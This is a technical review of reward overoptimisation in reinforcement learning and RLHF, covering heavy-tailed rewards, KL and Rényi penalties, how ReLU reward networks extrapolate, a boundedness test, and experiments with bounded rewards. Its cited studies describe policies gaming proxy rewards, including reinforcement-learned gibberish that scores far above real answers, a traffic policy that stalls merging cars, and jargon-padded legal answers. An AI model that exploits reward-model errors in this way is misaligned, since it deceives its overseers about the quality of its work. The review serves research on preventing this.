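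They examined the scores in two ways. A probability plot compares the sorted scores with those expected from a normal or an exponential distribution. Against an exponential distribution, a heavy tail bends upwards more and more steeply. The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores x₁, …, x_k and the next highest, x_(k+1), and computes

H = (1/k)·[log(x₁/x_(k+1)) + … + log(x_k/x_(k+1))].

If the chance of exceeding t falls like 1/t^a, H estimates 1/a, so H should be about 0.5 for a tail of 1/t². An analyst computes H for many values of k and looks for a range where it stays constant.

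The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores on Llama's texts, for which the Hill estimate never stabilised. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of the range but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the evidence favoured light tails.

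Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also used Starling's gradients to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. If a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama, its divergence from Llama would be 0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01), or about 13.35 nats. The paper gives the gain in average reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but this product is 0.019. The printed result would be right if Llama's average reward were −0.3329, so the authors probably dropped a minus sign. The gain is tiny either way. With the same divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could instead restrict itself to the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own texts.

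Later work shows that a stronger search can find much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a newer reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. It gave random tokens an average score of −3.4 and reference answers from GPT-5 an average of 17.5. Gibberish found by reinforcement learning averaged 33.6 with one method and 43.8 with another, and sampling random sequences would not have revealed that such high scores were possible.

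This doesn't prove that the reward is heavy-tailed under a normal starting policy. The search had no KL penalty, and a language model would hardly ever write such text. Llama's log-probability for Starling's best sequence is about −10 per token. At that rate, a policy that produced one particular gibberish text of 2,048 tokens 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 200 nats from the starting policy. The result matters more for training with a weak KL penalty or none.

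Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tails of toxicity scores for text from several language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index, a measure like H, by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The scores ran from 0 to 1, which also made light tails look heavy until Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale. A third apparent finding held at only one of five cut-offs for where the tail begins.

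Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues avoided the second problem by using unbounded rewards, and considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected toxicity results. Their samples were also reasonably large. If the tail is the top 5%, 16,000 texts give 800 observations, and the standard error of a tail index near zero would be about 0.035 by the formula Zhou uses for a different estimator.

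For scores bounded between 0 and 1, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score), separately for each prompt. Using only the few highest scores makes the estimate noisy, but using more introduces error from scores outside the tail.

A distribution with a tail index of zero can still be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. The tail e^(−√t) has an index of zero, yet a policy can raise its mean score by 10 with only 0.01 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy, by occasionally scoring one million. The exponential probability plot is a better test for such tails, although it too covers only the scores in the sample.

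A finite sample cannot show how a reward behaves at scores above those it contains. Gui and colleagues show that an error confined to the top fraction d of scores changes the expected result of best-of-N by at most N·d times the range of true value. A fault in the top millionth would therefore have almost no effect with 100 samples but could dominate with several million. A heavy tail may also be too mild to matter in practice. In their simulations, errors from one technically heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom) caused no decline in true value up to N = 512. On real answers, with 32 for each prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

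Strictly speaking, no language reward model has a heavy tail, because a model with a finite context can process only finitely many texts, and one of them has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward heavy-tailed in effect if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to very large values. The size of the maximum matters a lot. If the tail 1/t² stopped at a score of 100, a policy would have to produce top-scoring outputs about 10% of the time to raise its average score by 10. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would then be about 0.6 nats instead of 0.00015. The highest scores the researchers found in their reward models were below 100.

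A light-tailed reward can still have heavy-tailed error, because large positive errors can coincide with very low true values that cancel them out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. If it happened, a policy still couldn't reach extreme rewards while staying close to the starting policy, since that requires a heavy tail in the proxy itself, but true value would no longer be guaranteed to improve. They also note that earlier experiments found overoptimisation in reward models, even though the models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed light-tailed. They suggest this is because error and true value are not independent.

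### Bounded rewards and other penalties

Bounding each reward prevents a policy from using rare extreme rewards to raise its average. If every reward is passed through a sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1, a policy can raise its average reward by at most √(KL/2). For a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, that is less than 0.009. But bounding can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If its developers clipped the reward, the agent would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

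The bound also has to apply to each individual reward rather than to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies the sigmoid to the average reward, σ(E[U]), and then penalises divergence. Suppose the average starts at 0 and the penalty has strength 1. With the tail 1/t², a policy can raise the average to at least 10 with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats, which gives an objective of about 0.9998. If true value is normally distributed with variance 1, a policy that raised only true value could reach an objective of at most about 0.53. The objective can never exceed 1, and a policy can get close to 1 only by keeping its divergence near zero, so every nearly optimal policy gains almost no true value.

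As an alternative to KL, the blog post suggests limiting how much more likely any single output can become. If the limit is a factor of 1,000, the best a policy can do is produce only outputs with the top 0.1% of scores. With the tail 1/t², those scores average about 63, so the gain is finite. Best-of-N sampling already has such a limit, because it cannot make any output more than N times as likely.

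The Rényi divergences lie between this strict limit and KL, and give more weight to large ratios than KL does. The order-2 divergence is log Σ π(y)²/π₀(y). With the tail e^(−√t), raising the chance of a score above one million to 1 in 100,000 requires only 0.01 nats of KL but about 977 nats of order-2 divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in reward for tails of this kind. Their guarantee doesn't cover power laws such as 1/t². That distribution has infinite variance, so a policy could still gain any amount of reward with almost no order-2 divergence by spreading its extra probability over many score levels. Limiting a divergence of order above 2 would prevent this.

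Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They considered common open reward models light-tailed, so they gave theirs a heavier tail by raising each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which doesn't change how outputs rank. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model used only for evaluation rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score typically rose and levelled off. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the type of divergence. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, and β was 1 throughout, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty.

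Limiting the gain in the proxy doesn't ensure a gain in true value. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this second kind without assuming independence. They use the chi-squared divergence, χ², between the states and actions that the two policies visit. (The order-2 Rényi divergence is log(1 + χ²).) If the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the base policy, and one measures both gains in standard deviations, then

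true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain. The formula requires finite variances and a known correlation, and developers can estimate the correlation only if they have some access to the true reward.

The KL penalty can also fail because of the starting policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a starting policy that is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person or system would do. They prove that staying close to such a prediction in KL does not reliably control an advanced agent, even if staying close to the trusted policy itself would. They thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show this exact failure, but when they fine-tuned a language model, they found some evidence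 that the result could matter in practice.

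## How learned reward functions behave away from their training data

The tail of a language model's reward distribution depends on which texts the starting policy produces. In other tasks, an optimiser directly sets inputs such as a robot's speed or the dimensions of a part, and can move them far outside the range of the training data. The score there depends on how the reward network extrapolates, and a very common type of network extrapolates linearly.

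### Straight lines beyond the data

A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a simple function to every entry. A popular choice is relu(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each entry is called a unit, which is on when relu receives a positive number and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

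*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a ReLU network splits its input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and that its output is linear on each. This also holds for networks with convolutions, skip connections and pooling. Any ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, and from that point the output changes at a constant rate along the ray.

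Their theorem concerns classifiers, which score several classes and turn the scores into probabilities. If no two classes have scores with the same slopes in any region, a condition they consider very mild, the probability of some class tends to 1 along almost every ray, however little the inputs resemble the training data. The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow indefinitely, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have limits.

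A reward network has a single output, the reward, which eventually rises, falls or stays level along any ray. If it rises along even one ray, the reward is unbounded. This behaviour comes from the architecture. A network that sums bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points, which Hein and colleagues use for comparison, approaches a constant far from the data, and its output is always bounded.

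The theorem doesn't specify how far out the last straight piece begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost immediately outside the training range. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions just beyond that range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. For networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that the slope approaches its limit at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments covered ordinary networks of various depths.

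Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that training can find such a function if the data extend from the origin in every direction. When they restricted some inputs to one sign or held one fixed, the errors outside the training data were much larger. Speeds, prices and counts are never negative, so data on them don't extend in every direction.

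### Two rewards that fit the same data

Suppose all the training data have x between 0 and 1, where the true reward is x. Two small networks fit these data perfectly:

r₁(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1)

r₂(x) = relu(x) − 0.9·relu(x − 1)

| x | r₁(x) | r₂(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | −8 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | −998 | 100.9 |

The reward r₁ peaks at x = 1, while r₂ keeps rising by 0.1 for each unit of x. No amount of training or held-out test data from between 0 and 1 can distinguish them.

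Training doesn't determine which of them results either. The unit relu(x − 1) is off for every training example, so the training loss has zero gradient with respect to its weights, and its output weight, −2 or −0.9, stays at its random initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero, would make the problem worse by removing this unit's contribution, leaving a reward that keeps rising with a slope of about 1 as x grows.

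### An exact test for ReLU networks

The difference between r₁ and r₂ is visible in their weights. Suppose f is a ReLU network whose inputs can be any real numbers, and let f₀ be the same network with every bias set to zero. Then f is unbounded above if and only if f₀ is positive for some input.

The proof uses two facts about ReLU. First, relu(λt) = λ·relu(t) for every λ ≥ 0. Since f₀ contains only weights and ReLUs, it scales the same way, so f₀(λx) = λ·f₀(x). Second, ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that relu(a) and relu(b) never differ by more than a and b do.

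Now feed the same x into f and f₀ and compare them layer by layer. They start with no difference. At layer k, the weights multiply any existing difference by at most the matrix norm ‖W_k‖, the bias adds at most ‖b_k‖, and the ReLU doesn't enlarge the result. After the last layer, L, the outputs therefore differ by at most

C = ‖b_L‖ + ‖W_L‖·‖b_(L−1)‖ + ‖W_L‖·‖W_(L−1)‖·‖b_(L−2)‖ + …

This number doesn't depend on x, which gives both halves of the claim:

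- If f₀(d) > 0 for some d, then f(td) ≥ t·f₀(d) − C, which passes every number as t grows.
- If f₀ is never positive, then f(x) ≤ f₀(x) + C ≤ C for every x.

The direction d is the equivalent of an improving ray in a linear program. When no such d exists, C is an upper bound on the reward, and the network reaches its maximum because maximising it within each region is a linear program.

The test uses no data. For r₁, removing the bias gives relu(x) − 2·relu(x) = −relu(x), which is never positive, so r₁ is bounded. For r₂, it gives 0.1·relu(x), which is 0.1 at x = 1, so r₂ is unbounded and its final slope is 0.1.

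*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a related two-sided test. A ReLU network can output every real number if and only if the same network with its biases set to zero takes both positive and negative values. The earlier *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states this for networks with one hidden layer.

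If the inputs must satisfy linear constraints Ax ≤ b, only directions d with Ad ≤ 0 need checking. For a speed that can't be negative but has no upper limit, that leaves only d = 1. If every input has both a lower and an upper limit, there are no directions to check and the reward is bounded. The designer still has to check how high the maximum is and whether it occurs at a sensible input.

The test also works for GELU, a smooth function that many newer networks use in place of ReLU. GELU(t) and relu(t) never differ by more than about 0.17, so we can replace GELU with ReLU, drop the biases and repeat the proof with a larger C. A GELU network can diverge on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side, because it can combine units that grow to the right with units that grow to the left. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured one that did in *Exactness at Inference*.

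A network that passes the test may still give high scores very far from its data. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) gives a new proof that, for a ReLU network with at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input, the set of inputs scoring above any given threshold is either empty or unbounded. So even if such a reward has a maximum, some inputs arbitrarily far from the data score arbitrarily close to it.

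### What verification tools can handle

With a single input, the test takes two evaluations, f₀(1) and f₀(−1). With more inputs, one has to search over directions, but the search can be limited to the box where every input lies between −1 and 1, because shrinking a point towards zero doesn't change the sign of f₀. One can start with gradient ascent on f₀ inside this box, which takes little compute. If it finds a point where f₀ is positive, a single evaluation there confirms that the reward is unbounded, but a positive direction may still exist even if it finds none.

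An algorithm can rule out unbounded reward by solving a linear program in each of the network's linear regions. Froese and colleagues show that this takes time roughly proportional to n^(hd), where n is the width of the network, h the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. For one hidden layer of 100 units, n^(hd) is 10^4 with two inputs and 10^10 with five. A second hidden layer raises the last figure to 10^20. They also prove that no algorithm can be fundamentally faster in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

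Practical tools avoid visiting most regions. One approach uses a binary variable to represent whether each unit is on or off, then solves the problem with a mixed-integer solver. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) assumes that every input has finite limits and describes them as essential for useful bounds. The box supplies these limits, although the original question was about unbounded inputs.

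One difficulty is that f₀ is always 0 at the origin, and for r₁ it is also 0 at every negative x. The true maximum is then exactly 0, and a tool that computes approximate upper bounds may never reach 0. It can instead prove that f₀ ≤ ε on the box. By scaling, f(x) is then at most C + εm, where m is the largest absolute value among the inputs. With ε = 0.001 and inputs up to 1,000 in absolute value, the reward could exceed C by at most 1.

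*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of tasks from an annual contest for these tools, which give an idea of the network sizes involved. One well-known set uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These have five inputs and 300 hidden units, and a tool gets about two minutes per property. In the set most like the bias-free test, tools must check whether a safety condition holds over a whole bounded state space, for networks with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but its tasks cover only small changes to the pixels of a given image. The organisers of the transformer task cut the models down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

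A designer could therefore reasonably hope to prove a bound for a reward that depends on a handful of physical quantities. Proving one for a large network over a whole box is much harder, except for networks with special structure. The tools can also contain bugs. One set in the contest contains only properties that fail in hard-to-find places, so any tool that reports a proof there is probably wrong. A verdict of "unbounded" is easier to trust because it comes with a direction that anyone can check by running f₀ once.

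### The ceiling on a language reward model

The bias-free test doesn't apply to language reward models, because a text can't be multiplied by 1,000. With finitely many possible texts, the score also always has a maximum. In many of these models, the architecture puts an upper bound on the score that one can compute from the weights.

The model turns a text into a vector h of n numbers. RMS normalisation divides h by the square root of the average of its squared entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain aᵢ. Call the vector after the division u. The squares of its n entries average at most 1, so its length is at most √n. If a linear head with weights wᵢ and bias b turns the result into a score, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

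score = Σ wᵢaᵢuᵢ + b ≤ √n · √(Σ (wᵢaᵢ)²) + b.

The ceiling is therefore the norm of the head's weights, including the gains, times the square root of the width, plus the bias. It holds for any text, including gibberish.

The ceiling on the reward is usually too high to limit an optimiser in practice. If the hidden size n is 4,096, the head's weights including gains have norm 1, and the bias b is 0, the ceiling is 64. If the hidden vector u pointed in a random direction, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling would be 64 standard deviations above the average. Hidden vectors in real models aren't random, but a text would reach the ceiling only if u lined up perfectly with the head's weights. An optimiser could raise the reward from 2 to 50 without reaching the ceiling.

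A bound restrains the optimiser only if it is close to the scores that good answers get. Zhang, Huo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find gibberish that a reward model scored highly. With their more effective method, the gibberish scored on average two and a half times as high as GPT-5's answers, so the reward model's ceiling must have been at least that high. Halving the head's weights and bias would halve the ceiling, but it would halve every score too.

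### Data that leave the size of the reward open

The ceiling also moves during training, because human comparisons often don't determine how large the rewards should be. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if k out of m people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(k/(m − k)). The gap is 4.6 if 99 out of 100 people prefer A, and infinite if all 100 do. Datasets commonly contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every comparison unanimous.

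A large network may be able to rank every pair in its training data correctly. Multiplying all its scores by 2 then improves the fit, and multiplying them by 10 improves it further. No best fit exists, so the size of the rewards depends on when training stops or on a penalty the developer adds.

The simplest case is a single pair whose gap Δ is the only thing being trained. The loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), and gradient descent in small steps widens the gap at a rate of 1/(1 + e^Δ). Starting from 0, the gap reaches about 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000, growing so slowly that a developer might think it had settled. With an added penalty of λΔ²/2, it settles at about 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. The size of the gap then depends on the choice of λ, much as the 100,000 units of production depended on an arbitrary cap.

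The scale of the rewards matters because developers subtract a KL penalty from them rather than using them only to rank answers. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty's coefficient, β. Two reward models that rank all answers identically can therefore lead to very different amounts of optimisation at the same β. A larger scale also magnifies errors away from the training data. For example, doubling the output weights of r₂ doubles the slope of its unwanted rise.

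Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, has a similar problem. If the expert's policy is optimal for a reward r, it is also optimal for 10r and 1,000r. Other models of behaviour assume only that the expert tends to prefer better actions. They fix some differences in value between actions, but one can still add potential-based terms of any size to the reward without changing the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour is unbounded in all these models.

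When the learner has to act in a new environment, a cautious method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which this loss is infinite for every policy. The expert has three actions in the starting state and always takes the same one. One consistent reward is 0 in that state and k everywhere else. It is consistent because it makes all policies equally good in the expert's environment. In the new environment, a policy that always copies the expert loses gk/(1 − g) compared with the best policy under this reward, or 9k if the discount factor g is 0.9. Another consistent reward gives k for the expert's action, and under it any policy that departs from that action loses an amount proportional to k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, both losses are unbounded, and the method can't choose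 between policies.

The usual remedy is to confine each reward to the range from −1 to 1. This makes the worst case finite, but the box shape of the allowed set affects the result. One example has two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies. If rewards are drawn uniformly from the box and the discount factor g is close to 1, one of these policies is optimal with probability 1/6 instead of 1/4. A proposed alternative uses a differently shaped bounded set that treats all deterministic policies equally, and averages the consistent rewards within it. So far this method works only when the states and actions fit in a table.

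### Choosing designs from fixed data

Engineers face the problem of extrapolation most directly when they have records of past designs and can't run new experiments. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), describes the basic method, in which engineers train a surrogate model on the recorded designs and results. They then start from a known design and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the predicted result fastest. The typical failure, which the review calls objective hacking, is that the search exploits the surrogate's errors in regions without data.

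With r₂ as the surrogate, the slope is 0.1 everywhere beyond x = 1. At a step size of 1, each step adds 0.1 to x, so after 10,000 steps x is about 1,000 and the predicted score is about 101. The score keeps rising for as long as the search runs, so x is limited only by an arbitrary number of steps.

Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, were an early response. The method runs a few steps of this search, collects the designs it reaches, and retrains the surrogate with a penalty on high predictions for those designs. This could work well on r₂. A penalty at x = 1.5 would train the unit relu(x − 1), which the original data never activated, and push its output weight below −0.9. The surrogate passes the bias-free test once that weight is −1 or lower.

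Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that the first few steps of a search cover only a small part of the region without data. For example, the surrogate relu(x) − 1.2·relu(x − 1) + 0.5·relu(x − 3) falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.6 at x = 3, so a search in small steps from the data would stop near x = 1 and generate no penalties further out. But beyond x = 3 the surrogate rises by 0.3 per unit and reaches 299.7 at x = 1,000, and an optimiser that takes larger steps could find that rise.

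Their method, IGNITE, penalises surrogates whose average prediction changes a lot when the weights shift slightly. The idea is that if the true function corresponds to a nearby setting of the weights, and predictions barely change between the two settings, the surrogate can't be far wrong. Adding this penalty to existing methods improved their results by up to 9.6%. But IGNITE computes the penalty only on the recorded designs. The unit that separates r₁ and r₂ is off for all of those designs, so both get the same penalty. A real surrogate has many units that are active on the data, and the penalty may well improve how those extrapolate.

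More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that a surrogate can be accurate on average and still useless for finding the best design. One proof concerns a class of convex functions whose inputs and values all lie between 0 and 1. These functions are easy to learn on average from random samples, and easy to minimise if the algorithm can query them. Yet no algorithm with only a reasonable number of samples can guarantee a result within about 0.5 of the minimum. The samples contain too little information about the small region where the minimum lies, so the problem arises even though the functions are bounded.

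Qian and colleagues prove that a surrogate that is accurate along the optimiser's path is enough for several standard algorithms, including gradient descent on convex functions. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but the path depends on the surrogate, so a designer can't easily check in advance whether the requirement is met. If the designer can run a few real evaluations, it is more direct to test the designs the surrogate scores highest.

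UGTL builds sequences of improving designs from the records, giving the surrogate's gradient less weight where its predictions are uncertain. It then trains a generative model on these sequences to propose new designs. Across five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard benchmark, UGTL had the best average rank among 25 methods, at 3.1. The ranking only compares the methods with one another, so it doesn't show how close any of them came to the best possible design.

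## Training experiments with and without a bound

The weights of a reward network can show whether its reward has a ceiling, but not whether a missing ceiling would spoil a training run. To test that, researchers train a policy on a proxy reward and measure a true reward that the training never uses. They vary the bound, or the amount of optimisation, and track how the true reward changes.

### More optimisation of a fixed proxy

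In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policy networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road so the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars were stuck. It happened even though the proxy was bounded by the cars' top speed.

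Later work showed that a large network can avoid this outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and penalised the policy when the states it visited and the actions it took differed from those of a base policy. The trained policy then earned more true reward than the base policy. A penalty on changes in action probabilities, the usual kind for language models, was hard to tune in some of the tasks.

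With language models, the true reward is usually human judgement, which is expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models to the labels. When they optimised a language model against one of these proxies, the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the gain in gold score was close to

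d·(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling, and

d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since the divergence is d², best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the divergence at which it peaks. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 nats.

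The gold score would not have fallen if the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, so they must have been of another kind. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The score depended only on how far the policy had moved, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their training settings.

They found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The achievable gain grows roughly like the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation s, and no method can gain more than

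s·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the chance that a given response suits the current prompt. With p = 1, the limit is 4.2s for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2s for 300,000. A hundred times more data therefore raises the limit by less than a quarter. Once the KL budget exceeds about log(pM), further optimisation mostly adds risk.

Some imperfect proxies do not produce a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so using it to choose the best of N samples does no harm. Other proxies do harm early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained to answer legal questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, measured on 84 test questions. By the end of the run, on a larger set of 320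 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had also gained citations and legal jargon, and were on average 86 words longer.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues report a similar decline for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

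### Bounding a learned reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the bound itself. They started from Gemma2-2B, an open language model with 2 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on the preferred answers in a dataset of about 33,000 examples. They also fitted a reward model, which ranked about 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and trained the language model against it with PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the starting model's.

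With the raw reward r, the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate fell. Fu and colleagues then capped the reward, for instance by replacing r with min(r, 5), so that a score above 5 earned nothing extra. Lower caps led to lower reward model scores and higher win rates. Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

Their own method replaces r with

σ(r − r_ref), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

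and r_ref is the score of the starting model's answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the probability, according to the reward model, that people prefer the new answer to the old one. It averages 0.5 at the start of training and can't exceed 1. Raising r − r_ref from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, and raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. They averaged over ten reference answers per prompt, although one worked about as well.

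After one pass through the training data, they compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that can adjust win rates for answer length. In the table, m, s, min and max are the running mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the reward.

| Method | Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 2,008 |
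| Standardised | (r − m)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped | r, kept between m − s and m + s | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − a high reference score) | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Averaged model | r from five reward models merged into one | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Min-max | (r − min)/(max − min) | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, a model trained on the raw reward strung together technical and cosmic words with hardly any meaning. The averaged reward model did fairly well without any bound, so a bound isn't the only remedy. But during a second pass through the data, the win rates of the averaged model and min-max scaling fell, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

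### Why clipping failed

Unlike the fixed limit in min(r, 5), the clipped reward's upper limit moves with the policy, so the reward has no limit over a whole run. Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the limit at 1. Once the policy scores 1 on average, the limit is 2, and the policy can earn more by raising its scores again. Standardising has the same weakness, because it always rewards an answer for beating the current average.

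Min-max scaling also uses moving limits, yet it reached 67%. The likely difference is that min-max scaling makes each point worth less as the range of scores grows. If the range grows from 10 to 40, a point is worth 0.025 instead of 0.1, while the KL penalty stays the same. With clipping, a point inside the band is always worth 1. This explanation fits the formulas, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect.

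Reward hacking can occur even with a fixed bound. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid, σ(3(x − 3)), where x = r − r_ref. It also stays between 0 and 1, but its slope is about 0.0004 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = 3. Learning was slow at first, and reward hacking followed. At x = 3 the reward model predicts a 95% chance that the new answer is preferred, but Fu and colleagues found that predictions above about 80% no longer matched the judge's win rates well. The steep sigmoid therefore gave the strongest incentive where the reward was unreliable. The ordinary sigmoid is a better choice because it is steepest at x = 0, where the predicted chance is 50%, though at 80% it still has 64% of its maximum slope.

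The bound of 1 by itself hardly limits how far the policy can move. The reward starts at an average of 0.5, so optimisation can add at most 0.5. With their usual KL coefficient of 0.005, the best policy could have a divergence of up to 0.5/0.005 = 100 nats, ten times the divergence from choosing the best of 60,000 samples. The bound rules out the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but the gradual flattening probably mattered more in these runs.

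### Why the effect shrinks under GRPO

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come, and updates the policy according to how much the results exceed the prediction. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic hard to train. They prove that if each step's reward is below 1 in size, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − g)², where g is the discount factor. This guarantee is weak, since the limit is a million at their discount factor of 0.999. Their training curves are better evidence, and show a much steadier critic with the sigmoid.

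The critic matters because some of the failures were breakdowns in training rather than reward hacking. When Gemma2-9B was trained on a second dataset with the raw reward, the proxy score rose and then collapsed, and the win rate fell to zero. A policy that exploits its reward gets a high proxy score, so the collapse of both measures means that training broke down. The sigmoid prevented this as well.

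GRPO, another common algorithm, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, five in these experiments, and gives answer i the advantage

(rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

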